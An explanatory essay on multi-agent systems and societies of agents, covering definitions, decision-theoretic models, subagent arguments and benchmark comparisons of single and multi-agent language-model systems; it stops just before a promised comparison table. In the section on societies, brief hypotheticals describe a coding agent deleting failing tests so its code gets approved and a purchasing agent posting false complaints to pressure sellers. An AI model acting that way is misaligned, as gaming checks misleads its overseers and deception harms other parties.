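# Multi-agent systems and societies of agents: shared goals, changing membership and emergent group behaviour

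## What multi-agent systems and societies of agents are

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact with one another. An agent here is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. It can be a robot or a person, but in computer science it is usually a program. A society of agents is a population of agents that have their own goals and interact over time under some shared rules. Writers disagree about whether the members of a society must also be free to join and leave, and whether a society is one kind of multi-agent system or needs its own theory.

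### Agents and the systems they form

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in what they add to perceiving and acting. Huhns and Stephens, in their 1999 textbook chapter *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, also require an agent to reason, and they assume that it can communicate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) requires only observation and action, often with a specified goal. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), treat feedback as most important, since an agent observes the effects of its actions and adapts to them.

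Most agents built today run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete.

Several agents can run on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), nine agents share a model but count as separate agents because each has its own conversation with it, has no access to the others' reasoning or history, and exchanges information with them only through messages and shared files. Similarly, *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) treats a system as a single agent if one instance of a model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in a single loop, however many tools it uses.

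A subagent is an agent that works as part of a larger agent and serves that agent's goal. An orchestrator is the agent or program that creates subagents, assigns their tasks and collects their results. *MALBO* (2025) describes a research system in which a lead agent plans the work and subagents gather information in parallel. *MAS-Orchestra* notes that "sub-agent" can mean a whole language model or just a skill that a model calls on, depending on the author.

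An open system is a multi-agent system that agents can enter and leave while it runs. In a closed system, the designer settles the membership beforehand.

### Two examples and three questions

A company might run three agents to write software: a planner that breaks each request into steps, an executor that writes the code, and a reviewer that checks the code and sends it back if it fails. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a team as its example of agents that have different functions but no objectives of their own.

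In a hypothetical market, agents buy for different owners. One buys groceries for a household, another books flights for a firm, and the sellers have agents too. Each agent reads descriptions, compares prices and closes deals. A platform sets the rules of trade.

Three questions separate these cases: whose goals the agents serve, who decides which agents belong, and where the decisions happen.

All three agents in the coding team serve the company's aim of working software. Even when the reviewer rejects the executor's code ten times in a row, the two are dividing the labour, because the reviewer has no objective apart from the code. In the market, each agent serves its owner. Two purchasing agents may both be instructed to get the lowest price, but each seeks it for its own owner, and if one seat remains on the plane, only one of them can have it. Lee and colleagues therefore ask whether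 an agent can pursue its objective even when doing so conflicts with the other agents or with the system as a whole, and they do not require the objectives to differ. A profit-seeking trader can do this, and it may comply with the market's purposes, ignore them or undermine them.

The company chooses the coding team and can replace the executor overnight. In the market, each owner decides whether to send an agent and when to withdraw it, though the platform may set conditions of entry. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a similar situation in a building in use, where the agents represent parties whose interests partly conflict and the membership changes. A designer there cannot assume a shared utility function, meaning a single numerical score for outcomes that all the agents try to maximise.

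Decision-making in the coding team has a centre. The team that Srinivasan and colleagues built shows in more detail how such a centre works. One project-manager agent receives the task, explores the existing code, splits the work into eight modules and hands each module to one of eight coder agents. The coders have direct links only to the manager, not to one another. Only the coders have tools for writing files. An ordinary program delivers the tasks and messages and wakes idle agents when something arrives for them, so the job of orchestrator is divided between the manager and this program. Even in so centralised a team, each coder decides how to write its own module. The market has no manager, and its prices result from many separate offers and refusals.

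### Where the answers come apart

The three questions are separate, although their answers go together in these two examples. One system has a single owner, a chosen membership and a central planner, while the other has many owners, free entry and decentralized decisions. Some of the oldest systems in the field combine these answers differently.

The contract net is a procedure for assigning tasks among agents. Durfee explains it in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* using a sensor network. An agent must monitor a wide area but cannot sense all of it from its position, so it acts as manager and splits the job into sensing subtasks. It announces each subtask and requires the contractor to have the right kind of sensor inside the required area. Agents that meet the requirements decide whether they are willing and able to do the subtask, and some bid. The manager then awards the subtask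 to the best bidder. If no acceptable bid arrives, it can repeat the announcement later, relax the requirements or divide the work differently.

Researchers designed the procedure for an open environment, where a manager is unlikely to know every possible contractor, so it broadcasts its announcement to agents it has never dealt with. The arrangement serves one goal, a picture of the area, but no one listed the participants in advance, and each contractor decided for itself whether to take part.

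The coding team could also work this way. Suppose the software needs a security test that none of the three agents can perform. The planner announces the job, agents outside the company bid, and the winner joins for an afternoon and then leaves. The project still has one goal, but its membership is now open. If the hired agent belongs to another firm that charges a fee, the goals become mixed too, since the agent serves the project only because the project pays its owner. The original contract net avoided this complication because, as Durfee and Rosenschein point out in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, its agents bid honestly and without payment, and do tasks for others without needing a reason to.

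Agents with separate goals can also form a group with closed membership. Durfee and Rosenschein mention PERSUADER, a program in which agents represented the opposing sides in a labour dispute, so the dispute determined who took part. Both sides wanted a contract, but they ranked the possible contracts very differently. Durfee and Rosenschein leave open whether the two sides had a common goal, and they add the case of competitors who share the goal of holding a competition while each tries to win it. Almost any group has a common goal if the goal is described broadly enough. It is more useful to describe goals in terms of the outcomes the agents actually have to choose between, and the two sides in a labour dispute plainly disagree about those.

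Finally, agents that make separate decisions may still share a goal, as those in the sensor network do. Once the network is in place, it can be better for each sensor agent to interpret its own data and pass on selected results than to send all its raw data to one central site for interpretation. Durfee observes that sending everything might take a tremendous amount of unnecessary communication.

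### How the words changed their meaning

Much of the confusion about multi-agent systems comes from the history of the term, which has referred at different times to nearly opposite things.

Early research in distributed artificial intelligence concentrated on distributed problem solving, or how several computers can solve a problem together. Durfee says the agents need both coherence, meaning they are disposed to work together, and competence, meaning they know how to do it well. Researchers in distributed problem solving mostly assumed coherence and studied competence. Typical experiments measured how quickly a network of sensing computers could produce a map of vehicle movements, and how well it coped with lost messages or failed machines.

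Researchers could reasonably take coherence for granted while one laboratory programmed all the machines. But according to Durfee and Rosenschein, writing in 1994, the assumption did not fit the social systems on which researchers had modelled their work. Economics and game theory study individuals who do not simply do as they are told. Researchers in a new branch of the field, called "multi-agent systems", therefore assumed only that each agent would be rational, meaning that it would maximise its own payoff. They asked under what conditions such agents would tell the truth, strike deals and share resources. In the vocabulary of that time, the market of purchasing agents was a multi-agent system and the coding team was distributed problem solving.

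The contrast had faded by 1994, when people were applying the newer term to anything made of interacting agents, where an "agent" could be a person or a single rule in a program. Durfee and Rosenschein wanted to restore the distinction and examined three tests that might do so. The first is whether the agents are benevolent, meaning that they help each other whenever they can. The second is whether they have common goals, which raises the difficulty about levels that PERSUADER illustrates. The third is whether a single designer made them all, but it is unclear how much that designer must decide. A legislator who sets laws for every agent is a common designer of a sort, yet in an open society very different agents could come and go under those laws, each with its own lawful plans.

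Durfee and Rosenschein's most important finding is that an observer may be unable to tell a distributed problem-solving system from a multi-agent system by behaviour alone, because helpful agents with a common goal still distract one another, duplicate work and get in each other's way. The observer has to look inside the agents or find out how people designed the system. Anyone who claims that a group "acts like" a society has to take this into account. Durfee and Rosenschein also considered whether the two names might describe research programmes instead of kinds of system. On this view, researchers in distributed problem solving start with a known set of agents and vary the conditions in which they work, while multi-agent researchers hold the conditions steady and let the agents vary.

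Huhns and Stephens use "society" in two senses in the same chapter. They first introduce it as a convenient way to deal collectively with agents that are too numerous to deal with individually. This criterion depends only on number, so it would include a thousand warehouse robots under one owner but exclude three rival traders. Later in the chapter, a group of agents forms a small society by defining roles that carry commitments. An agent joins voluntarily and is then bound by the commitments of the role it takes. This second sense depends on membership much more than on size. The chapter uses "multiagent system" just as broadly. It counts a kitchen as one if the toaster and the coffee pot are intelligent enough and can arrange to finish at about the same time, even though they have no rival interests.

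With the arrival of language models, the term has moved further from its original meaning. In many recent papers, a multi-agent system is a program that calls a language model several times with different instructions. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) defines a multi-agent workflow W as a set of agents, a prompt for each, and a control flow that fixes the order in which they run and what passes between them. The workflow takes a question q and returns an answer y = W(q). The formula has no term for an agent's own interests or for agents joining or leaving. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that a common design uses a controller to pass work to tool-using agents, and acknowledges that many such systems lack the coordination, cooperation and negotiation that once characterized the field.

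La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, object that this literature has taken over an established term without the ideas behind it. In the older tradition, a social agent can reason about other agents' goals, negotiate with them and enlist their help. In most of the newer systems, designers script the roles through prompts or extra training and an orchestrator coordinates the agents. Some systems are little more than a majority vote among copies of a model. Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, describes an "identity crisis" and accuses researchers of rebranding orchestrated applications. The complaint about vocabulary is fair, and a reader can learn very little from the name alone. But it is no argument against building such programs, which are still multi-agent systems on the wide definition. *Constitutional governance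 for societies of AI agents in the built environment* still uses the term, preceded by "open", for parties who "do not form a team".

### Unified systems and three views of groups

The wide sense of "multi-agent system", any set of interacting agents whatever their goals, is now too common to change, so the narrow sense needs its own name. A unified system is a multi-agent system whose agents all serve one goal set for the whole, so that it can be described as one agent. In formal work, serving one goal usually means sharing one payoff. The coding team is a unified system, but the market is not. The sensor network with its unpaid contractors is also a unified system, even though its membership is open.

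There are three main views of what a group of agents is. The first is that a multi-agent system is a single agent whose members are subagents. The second is that a society is a different kind of thing from a single agent, because its members have their own goals and join and leave. The third is that a group can itself be an agent, with goals it acts on, even as its members change.

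## The view that a multi-agent system is one agent with subagents

The argument for treating a group as one agent starts with the case where every member receives the same reward for the same outcome. No member can then gain while another loses, so the group's only problem is to find the combination of actions that earns the most reward. A single agent controlling all of those actions would have the same problem.

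### One reward, one decision problem

The standard model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. A policy gives an action for every state. With t steps left, the most the agent can expect to earn from state s is

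V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t−1}(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

Boutilier extends this model to groups in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996). In a multiagent MDP, each of n agents chooses its own action, and the next state and the reward depend on the whole list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The agents all have the same utility function and can all see the state. The formula above still holds if we read a as the list. A joint policy, which specifies what every agent does in every situation, is then an ordinary policy whose actions have n parts, so any method that solves MDPs will find the best one. Guestrin, Koller and Parr explicitly treat the entire system as "a single, large Markov decision process" in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001).

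Ten agents with five actions each have only 50 individual actions between them, but 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, so comparing joint actions one by one quickly becomes impractical. But suppose the ten agents stand in a line and the total value is a sum of nine terms, each depending on one pair of neighbours and so having 5 × 5 = 25 entries. The planner can find the first agent's best reply to each action of the second, record the values, and move down the line in the same way, which takes 9 × 25 = 225 evaluations. Guestrin and colleagues use structure of this general kind, and their method also uses it to determine which agents need to coordinate and communicate. Here the division into agents is a way to break up a calculation, and an engineer could divide it differently without changing anyone's goal.

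The argument has a small gap even when every agent sees everything. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. A single planner controlling both would pick one side. Two robots that each flip a coin will collide half the time, although they have the same goal and the same view of the corridor. Boutilier discusses two remedies, imposing a convention (a "social law") and letting the agents learn one. A shared reward does not by itself make separate decision-makers act as one, but I would not count this heavily against the one-agent view, because conventions are easy to establish.

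### Subagents inside one program

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reach the one-agent view through software rather than decision theory. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is within an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. Under this definition, an agent can have other agents as parts.

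Franklin and Graesser's example is Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system. It has four parts: Wanderer moves around the file system, Compressor compresses files, Back-Up backs files up, and Sleepy puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part runs continuously, has its own access to commands for sensing and acting, and has a simple agenda. Each therefore meets their definition of an agent, and so does Sumpy as a whole. They conclude that Sumpy is both an agent and a multiagent system.

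Franklin and Graesser consider Wanderer autonomous even though Compressor can suppress its actions, just as a person in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous. They do not count every component as a subagent, though. In some layered programs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, so no layer does both and none qualifies.

Franklin and Graesser also refuse to call every cooperative group one agent. Scheduling agents that gather to arrange a meeting for their users share a goal, but they then disperse and may never form the same group again. The two call such a group a society, because it does not persist as an agent must. One could stretch the definition of an agent to count all the scheduling agents at a site as one, and Franklin and Graesser say the choice depends on what is useful in communicating, not on what is true. The Sumpy example therefore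 shows only that the one-agent description is available and convenient, and someone who prefers to describe Sumpy as four agents has made no mistake.

Huhns and Stephens give a more general reason for the one-agent view. They write that anything a distributed system computes can be moved to a single computer and optimised to be at least as efficient. The exception is when the data belong to independent organisations that want to keep them private, because then nobody can centralise the work. In *Collaborative systems and multiagent systems*, Munteanu and Sofran (2009) write that there is only one agent if every entity sends its perceptions to a single core process and receives its actions from it, so the information has to be centralised as well as the computation.

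### When the agents know different things

A small game shows how much depends on that condition. Two agents each see one fair coin, and neither sees the other's. Write s₁ and s₂ for the coins, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Each agent then picks a number, a₁ or a₂, which must be 0 or 1, without hearing from the other. They win a shared prize if

a₁ XOR a₂ = s₁ AND s₂.

XOR equals 1 when two numbers differ, and AND equals 1 only when both numbers are 1. So the agents should pick different numbers if both coins show heads, and the same number otherwise.

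Let f(s₁) be the number the first agent picks on seeing s₁, and g(s₂) the number the second picks on seeing s₂. To win every time, they would need all four of these to hold:

- f(0) XOR g(0) = 0
- f(0) XOR g(1) = 0
- f(1) XOR g(0) = 0
- f(1) XOR g(1) = 1

The XOR of the four left-hand sides is 0, because each of f(0), f(1), g(0) and g(1) appears exactly twice and any number XOR itself is 0. The XOR of the right-hand sides is 1. The four equations therefore can't all hold, so any pair of fixed strategies loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases and wins at most 75% of the time. The agents can reach 75% by always picking 0, which loses only when both coins show heads. Randomising does not help, even if both agents consult the same random number beforehand, because a random strategy is an average of fixed strategies and none of those beats 75%.

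A single planner who sees both coins wins every time by setting a₁ = s₁ AND s₂ and a₂ = 0. The prize, the available actions and the goal are the same as before, and only the information has changed. One bit of communication would also be enough, because the first agent could report its coin and pick 0, and the second could then pick s₁ AND s₂. This message raises the chance of winning from 75% to 100%, so it is worth a quarter of the prize. If sending it costs more than that, the agents do better not to communicate.

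A single designer can write both strategies in advance and choose the best joint policy, but each agent still has to carry out its part without seeing the other coin.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study the general version of this problem, which they model as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As in Boutilier's model, there is one reward, and both the reward and the next state depend on everyone's actions. But each agent receives its own observations and must act on its own history of them. A local policy maps that history to an action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. With one agent, the model reduces to a POMDP, the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole state.

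Bernstein and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy can achieve a total reward of at least K within a fixed number of steps. For an MDP the problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete and probably has no polynomial-time solution. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the solution and only had to check it. This version provably has no polynomial-time solution, and its worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

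The number of possible joint plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two actions and receives one of two signals after each step. A three-step plan must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 plans and a pair of agents has 128² = 16,384 joint plans. A five-step plan covers 31 situations, so the pair has 2⁶² joint plans, or about 4.6 billion billion.

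The proof applies the idea behind the coin game on a larger scale. Bernstein and colleagues start from the puzzle of whether square tiles can fill a grid so that neighbouring tiles match. They turn it into a task in which the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The agents are certain to avoid a penalty only if both choose tiles from the same valid tiling, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the puzzle.

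They also prove that the problem stays NEXP-complete for three or more agents even when the agents' combined observations reveal the state exactly. I find this the most telling of their results. Their combined knowledge doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, because no single agent has all of it.

These are worst cases, and the problem is easier for some teams. Goldman and Zilberstein show in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) that it is only NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so, if the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent's actions affect what happens to another or what it observes. The agents in such a team hardly interact except through the common reward.

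One step in the proof by Bernstein and colleagues supports the one-agent view. They point out that, given a joint policy, an evaluator can treat the whole group as a single POMDP agent whose observation is the list of everyone's observations, and calculate its expected reward in the usual way. So a unified system is one agent in the sense that a single objective ranks everything the group might do and an outsider can score its behaviour as one policy. But it makes decisions as one agent would only if its members can easily pool what they know, as the planner with both coins can.

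A defender of the view could reply that ordinary single agents also have parts that lack information held elsewhere in the agent. This seems right, and it means that an agent's decisions can be more or less unified, depending on how much of the relevant information reaches the place where it chooses its action.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

All of this assumed a shared reward. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, extends the one-agent view to members who want different things. The essay starts from a puzzle about preferences.

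Decision theorists usually describe an agent by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. This requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Wentworth imagines an agent that will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The agent does not prefer either pizza, since it would then accept the swap for the one it preferred. If it still refuses when someone offers a little money with the swap, it is not indifferent either, so giving each pizza a number cannot explain its choices.

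If one member of a committee prefers pepperoni pizza, another prefers mushroom, and each can veto any swap, the committee will keep whichever pizza it has. No series of swaps can leave both members worse off, because each member would veto any swap that made things worse for them. Wentworth concludes that such a committee behaves as one agent with incomplete preferences, and that subagents are a natural way to model such an agent.

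The main reply is *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth himself and David Lorell. They argue that a veto committee misses opportunities that its members would all like to take, and that the members can fix this by agreeing in advance. In their pizza example, the first member ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and the second ranks mushroom over anchovy over pepperoni. The committee is equally likely to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni, or to start with pepperoni and be offered mushroom. The second member would veto the swap to pepperoni, and the first would veto the swap to mushroom, so the committee would end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time.

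If the members had agreed beforehand to accept both offers, they would get pepperoni half the time and mushroom the other half. The agreement gives them mushroom where the vetoes would have left them with anchovy. Both members prefer mushroom to anchovy, so both should sign it. As a committee signs more such agreements, its vetoes matter less and it acts more like an agent with complete preferences.

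The reply works only if the members can bind themselves before they know which offer will come. Otherwise the member who is about to lose will use its veto. The reply also raises the question of how much weight each member's preferences should get, which belongs to the theory of group agents. The veto is a bigger restriction for the one-agent view, because Wentworth's argument covers groups that can act only by unanimous consent, and most markets do not work that way. In the hypothetical market from the previous section, for example, the household's purchasing agent cannot block the firm's purchase of a flight.

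### How engineers build orchestrator systems

Most systems of language-model agents built in 2025 and 2026 are intended to serve one goal, so they are good cases for applying the one-agent view. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common designs in enough detail to compare them.

In the orchestrator design, which they call centralized, work proceeds in rounds:

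1. The orchestrator reads the task and divides it into subtasks.
2. It sends each subtask to a subagent, which runs its own loop of reasoning and tool calls and keeps its own memory.
3. The subagents report to the orchestrator and have no links with each other.
4. The orchestrator checks the reports and either starts another round or combines them into an answer.

If the question is about a company merger, for example, one subagent studies regulation and news, another reads the company's official filings, and a third assesses the effect on operations. The designer has to decide how the orchestrator combines their results, whether it can overrule a subagent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the system should stop.

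Kim and colleagues test three other designs. Independent agents work in isolation, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. Decentralized agents debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid design has an orchestrator and also lets subagents exchange some messages directly.

If Huhns and Stephens are right that distributed work can move to one machine, it should be possible to replace a multi-agent system with one agent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a procedure for doing this with any workflow whose agents all run on the same language model. The program keeps a single conversation history. For each role, such as the planner, it adds that role's instructions to the end of the history and has the model continue. It carries out any tool call and records the result before moving to the next role. The model can reuse stored computations for text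 already processed, so each turn requires processing only the new text.

This simulation also changes what information the agents have. The history keeps all the previous context, so the reviewer in a simulated coding team can read everything the executor wrote along the way, whereas a separate reviewer might have seen only the finished code. The procedure therefore meets Munteanu and Sofran's condition by merging the agents' information. But the merged reviewer may well reach different verdicts from the separate one, so a company that wants an independent review of its code has a reason to keep the executor and reviewer apart, even though they serve the same goal.

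### Comparisons of one agent with several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a general argument that one agent should do at least as well as several. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents would pass to one another after reading C. Processing information cannot add to it, so

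I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Any method of answering from M is also open to an agent that has C, since the agent could write the messages itself and then apply the method. The planner in the coin game has the same advantage, because it can always imitate the two separate players.

The inequality applies to the best possible use of C, which real language models do not achieve because they often fail to use relevant material in long or noisy contexts. If a model effectively works with a degraded version of C, we can no longer infer from the inequality whether that version is better or worse than a good set of messages. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that several agents will become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly.

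Tran and Kiela tested the argument with four language models on questions that require connecting several facts. Each system had the same budget of "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning. A single agent spent the whole budget in one pass. The main multi-agent design split it among a planned sequence of workers, and four others used parallel subtasks, specialised roles, debate, or independent answers with a judge. They report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, a DeepSeek model working alone correctly answered 38.3% of the questions in one set, compared with 33.2% for the sequence of workers.

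The results for Google's Gemini models are less clear. With a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone on the other question set, and 66.0% with either the sequence of workers or debate. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent's visible reasoning levels off well below the requested budget, while several calls produce more of it. The single agent may therefore have used fewer reasoning tokens than the multi-agent systems, even though their budgets were equal.

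Much of this research compares systems that use unequal amounts of computation. A group of agents calls the model many times, so a fair comparison gives a single model many attempts too. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies for this problem. Several agents had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared or reversed against repeated sampling from one model. In one of the studies, single answers were correct 67.0% of the time on average, and five debating agents reached 71.5%. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, taken before they debated, reached 74.7%, so the gain over single answers was not evidence that debate helped.

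Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can make a group of agents less accurate. If each round corrects 20% of the agents that were wrong and misleads 10% of those that were right, accuracy moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, so a group that starts above two thirds will get worse. He also proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer when all the agents received the same input. Agents that know different things can gain information from discussion, but they have to share what they know and use it well. In his experiment with evidence divided among the agents, a debating group scored worse than random guessing.

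The case for several agents is stronger on long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) summarises a proof that their relative advantage grows with task depth. It also describes a system that completed a million-step task without error by making each step a separate subtask. The paper traces the disagreement to the assumption in the sceptics' theorems that a model's accuracy at each step does not depend on how much text is already in its context. If a crowded context causes mistakes, giving each agent a short context can be worth losing some information.

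Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested nine models in five designs on six sets of tasks that require an agent to act and respond to results, for a total of 260 configurations. All the systems had the same prompts and tools, and matched budgets for reasoning. The orchestrator design compared with a single agent as follows.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator |
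|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft setting | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks divide into parts that agents can research at the same time, but the planning tasks do not. To craft an item, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the item. The orchestrator assigned one subagent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the tasks and multi-agent designs, the average change in performance was −0.3%, so a designer who knows nothing about the task has no reason to expect a gain. Coordination also takes time, as orchestrator systems needed 27.7 turns on average and single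 agents needed 7.2.

Kim and colleagues infer a rule of thumb from their data that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. I would treat this figure with caution because it comes from a statistical interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents. Under a stricter analysis that accounts for there being only six sets of tasks, they report the interaction as directional rather than confirmed. The rule did match 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work, the two sets they tested with smaller samples. If the rule holds, single agents will be preferable on more tasks as models improve, because they will pass the threshold more often.

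We can't tell from these success rates whether a system is one agent. The orchestrator and its subagents served the user's task in both tests, but performance rose by four fifths in the financial test and fell by half in the planning test. A unified system can be badly organised, and a group of rivals might outperform a single agent without having a common goal.

The failures that Kim and colleagues counted are more informative about whether a multi-agent system acts as one agent. They recorded "coordination failures", a category that single agents did not have, in which agents misread messages, came into conflict over who should do what, or lost track of the shared state. The rate was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% in decentralized debate and 12.4% in the hybrid design. One would expect such errors when agents with the same goal hold different information, as in the coin game. They measure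 how far a system falls short of deciding as one agent, but they are not evidence of conflicting goals. To find conflicting goals, an experimenter would have to give a subagent some way to do well at the expense of the whole, and these benchmarks score only the joint result.

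## The view that a society of agents is a different kind of thing

Performance tests for teams of agents score one joint result, which makes sense because the members all work for the same party. The market of purchasing agents has no such result. If one household gets cheap groceries and another pays too much, the market has neither passed nor failed. Writers who hold that a society is a different kind of thing from a single agent start from cases like this but disagree about what else a society needs.

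### Systems that fall short of a society

Lee and colleagues give the most detailed recent definition of a society of agents. It requires individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity. For each requirement, they describe a system that is not a society because it lacks that property.

The agents in the coding team lack individualised objectives, so the whole system "remains the minimal unit of independent action". A simple test is to remove the shared goal. If the company cancels the software, the agent that reviews the code has nothing left to do. By contrast, an agent that books flights for a firm through a trading platform still has flights to book if the platform closes, and can look for them elsewhere. It can also work against the platform while it is open, for instance by posting false complaints to push sellers into cutting their prices.

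If the executor in the coding team deleted the tests that its code kept failing, the company would treat this as a fault, not as the executor's side of a dispute. That answer is harder to defend if training has given the executor a lasting tendency to get code approved whether or not it works. Such an executor can pursue an objective that conflicts with the system's, and so meets the criterion. Whether a system meets it therefore depends on whether we look at the goals people assigned to the agents or the goals that best explain what the agents do.

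In the example that lacks rules and governance, agents scattered across the internet gather information, post content and negotiate for their users, but share no protocol, norms or way to settle disputes. A platform would supply the missing rules and governance if it fixed how the agents interact, made them disclose certain facts and penalised manipulation. Lee and colleagues draw on social contract theory, in which a society consists of people who accept common constraints as the terms of living together.

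The definition gives no minimum size, but two or three agents negotiating prices are too few to form communities or set off cascades of changing opinion, even if they have separate goals, rules and autonomy. Commercial chatbots operate at a large enough scale, since they serve billions of users, but they form no lasting relationships and do not influence one another over time.

### Trading programs as a society of firms

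On this definition, an agent is autonomous if it makes most of its own decisions, even when a user has given it a high-level goal. The test case is a financial exchange where many trading programs deal with each other under strict rules, each for its own firm's profit. Because the programs rigidly carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, Lee and colleagues describe the exchange as a society of firms rather than programs and attribute any collective pattern to human design choices.

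The first half of this is convincing. When two such programs undercut each other, it is natural to say the firms are competing, and a firm that dislikes the result can rewrite its program. But the claim about patterns is too strong. Suppose one shop's program always charges 1% less than its rival, while the other shop relies on its reputation and always charges 10% more. Each round of updates multiplies the prices by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, so after 30 rounds they are about thirteen times as high. People wrote both rules, but nobody at either shop chose the spiral, and nobody could have predicted it from one program alone.

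Oddly, the criterion also implies that if every trading program were replaced with a language-model agent that reasoned its way to exactly the same orders, the exchange would change from a society of firms into a society of agents. That distinction would be useful for working out who made a decision, though not for studying price movements.

### Definitions that start from membership

Before language models, researchers mostly defined agent societies by who could belong to them. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes agent societies in the classical sense as open systems that contain different kinds of agents and are regulated by roles and norms.

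One working definition in this tradition describes a society of agents as a multi-agent system that is open, organised, persistent and situated. It is open if agents can enter and leave freely. It is organised if groups of agents carry out its work, so that an agent can distinguish what individuals do from what groups do. It is persistent if these forms of organisation last whichever agents come and go, as long as a minimum number remain. It is situated if the agents operate in a definite environment, real or simulated, whose objects can play a part in what they do.

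An organisation can persist only if it is separate from its agents. A marketplace might have an office that settles disputes, and the office can survive after every agent that once staffed it has left. In *A Short Note on the Bounds of the Organizational Approach to MAS*, da Rocha Costa makes the same separation by letting a designer specify roles and organisations independently of the agents that will fill them. On this account, a society differs from an organisation because it has a further level above its organisations, made up of systems such as production, education, law and politics. The dispute office would belong to a legal system that also makes and changes the rules.

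In *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (2005), Horling and Lesser list societies as one of nine ways to organise agents, along with teams, coalitions, congregations and others. They describe a society as a long-lived environment where agents with different goals, abilities and levels of rationality meet, and which persists as agents come and go. Their standard example is an electronic marketplace, but markets are also one of the nine, so the categories overlap. A society can also contain teams and coalitions.

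Their account also distinguishes a society by its social laws, which may carry penalties. They illustrate these with work by Shoham and Tennenholtz on robots that travel across a grid to reach their tasks. A central planner would have to track too many possible encounters, and robots that negotiated at every step would spend too much effort doing so. The designers therefore work out traffic laws in advance that guarantee that no robots collide and that each arrives within a limited time. These laws only restrict how a robot may carry out a task it already has, whereas an orchestrator gives a subagent its task. But one warehouse owner could impose the same laws on its own robots, so such laws do not show that the agents have separate goals.

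### Designed systems and internet-wide societies

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, distinguishes a society of agents from a local system by how each comes about. In a local system, developers define the agents' roles, the order of their tasks and their objectives. It has a human orchestrator, an organisational boundary and a central point of control. Ruan contrasts this with OpenClaw, agent software that appeared in late 2025 and runs on separate users' own machines. These agents find each other through open registries, acquire skills that strangers have published, and meet on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Only shared protocols connect them, and the pattern of their interactions comes from their own choices.

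This view describes two common arrangements well, but it combines several differences that can occur separately. The contract net, for example, has open membership and a shared goal, so it fits neither side of the contrast.

The definitions compare as follows.

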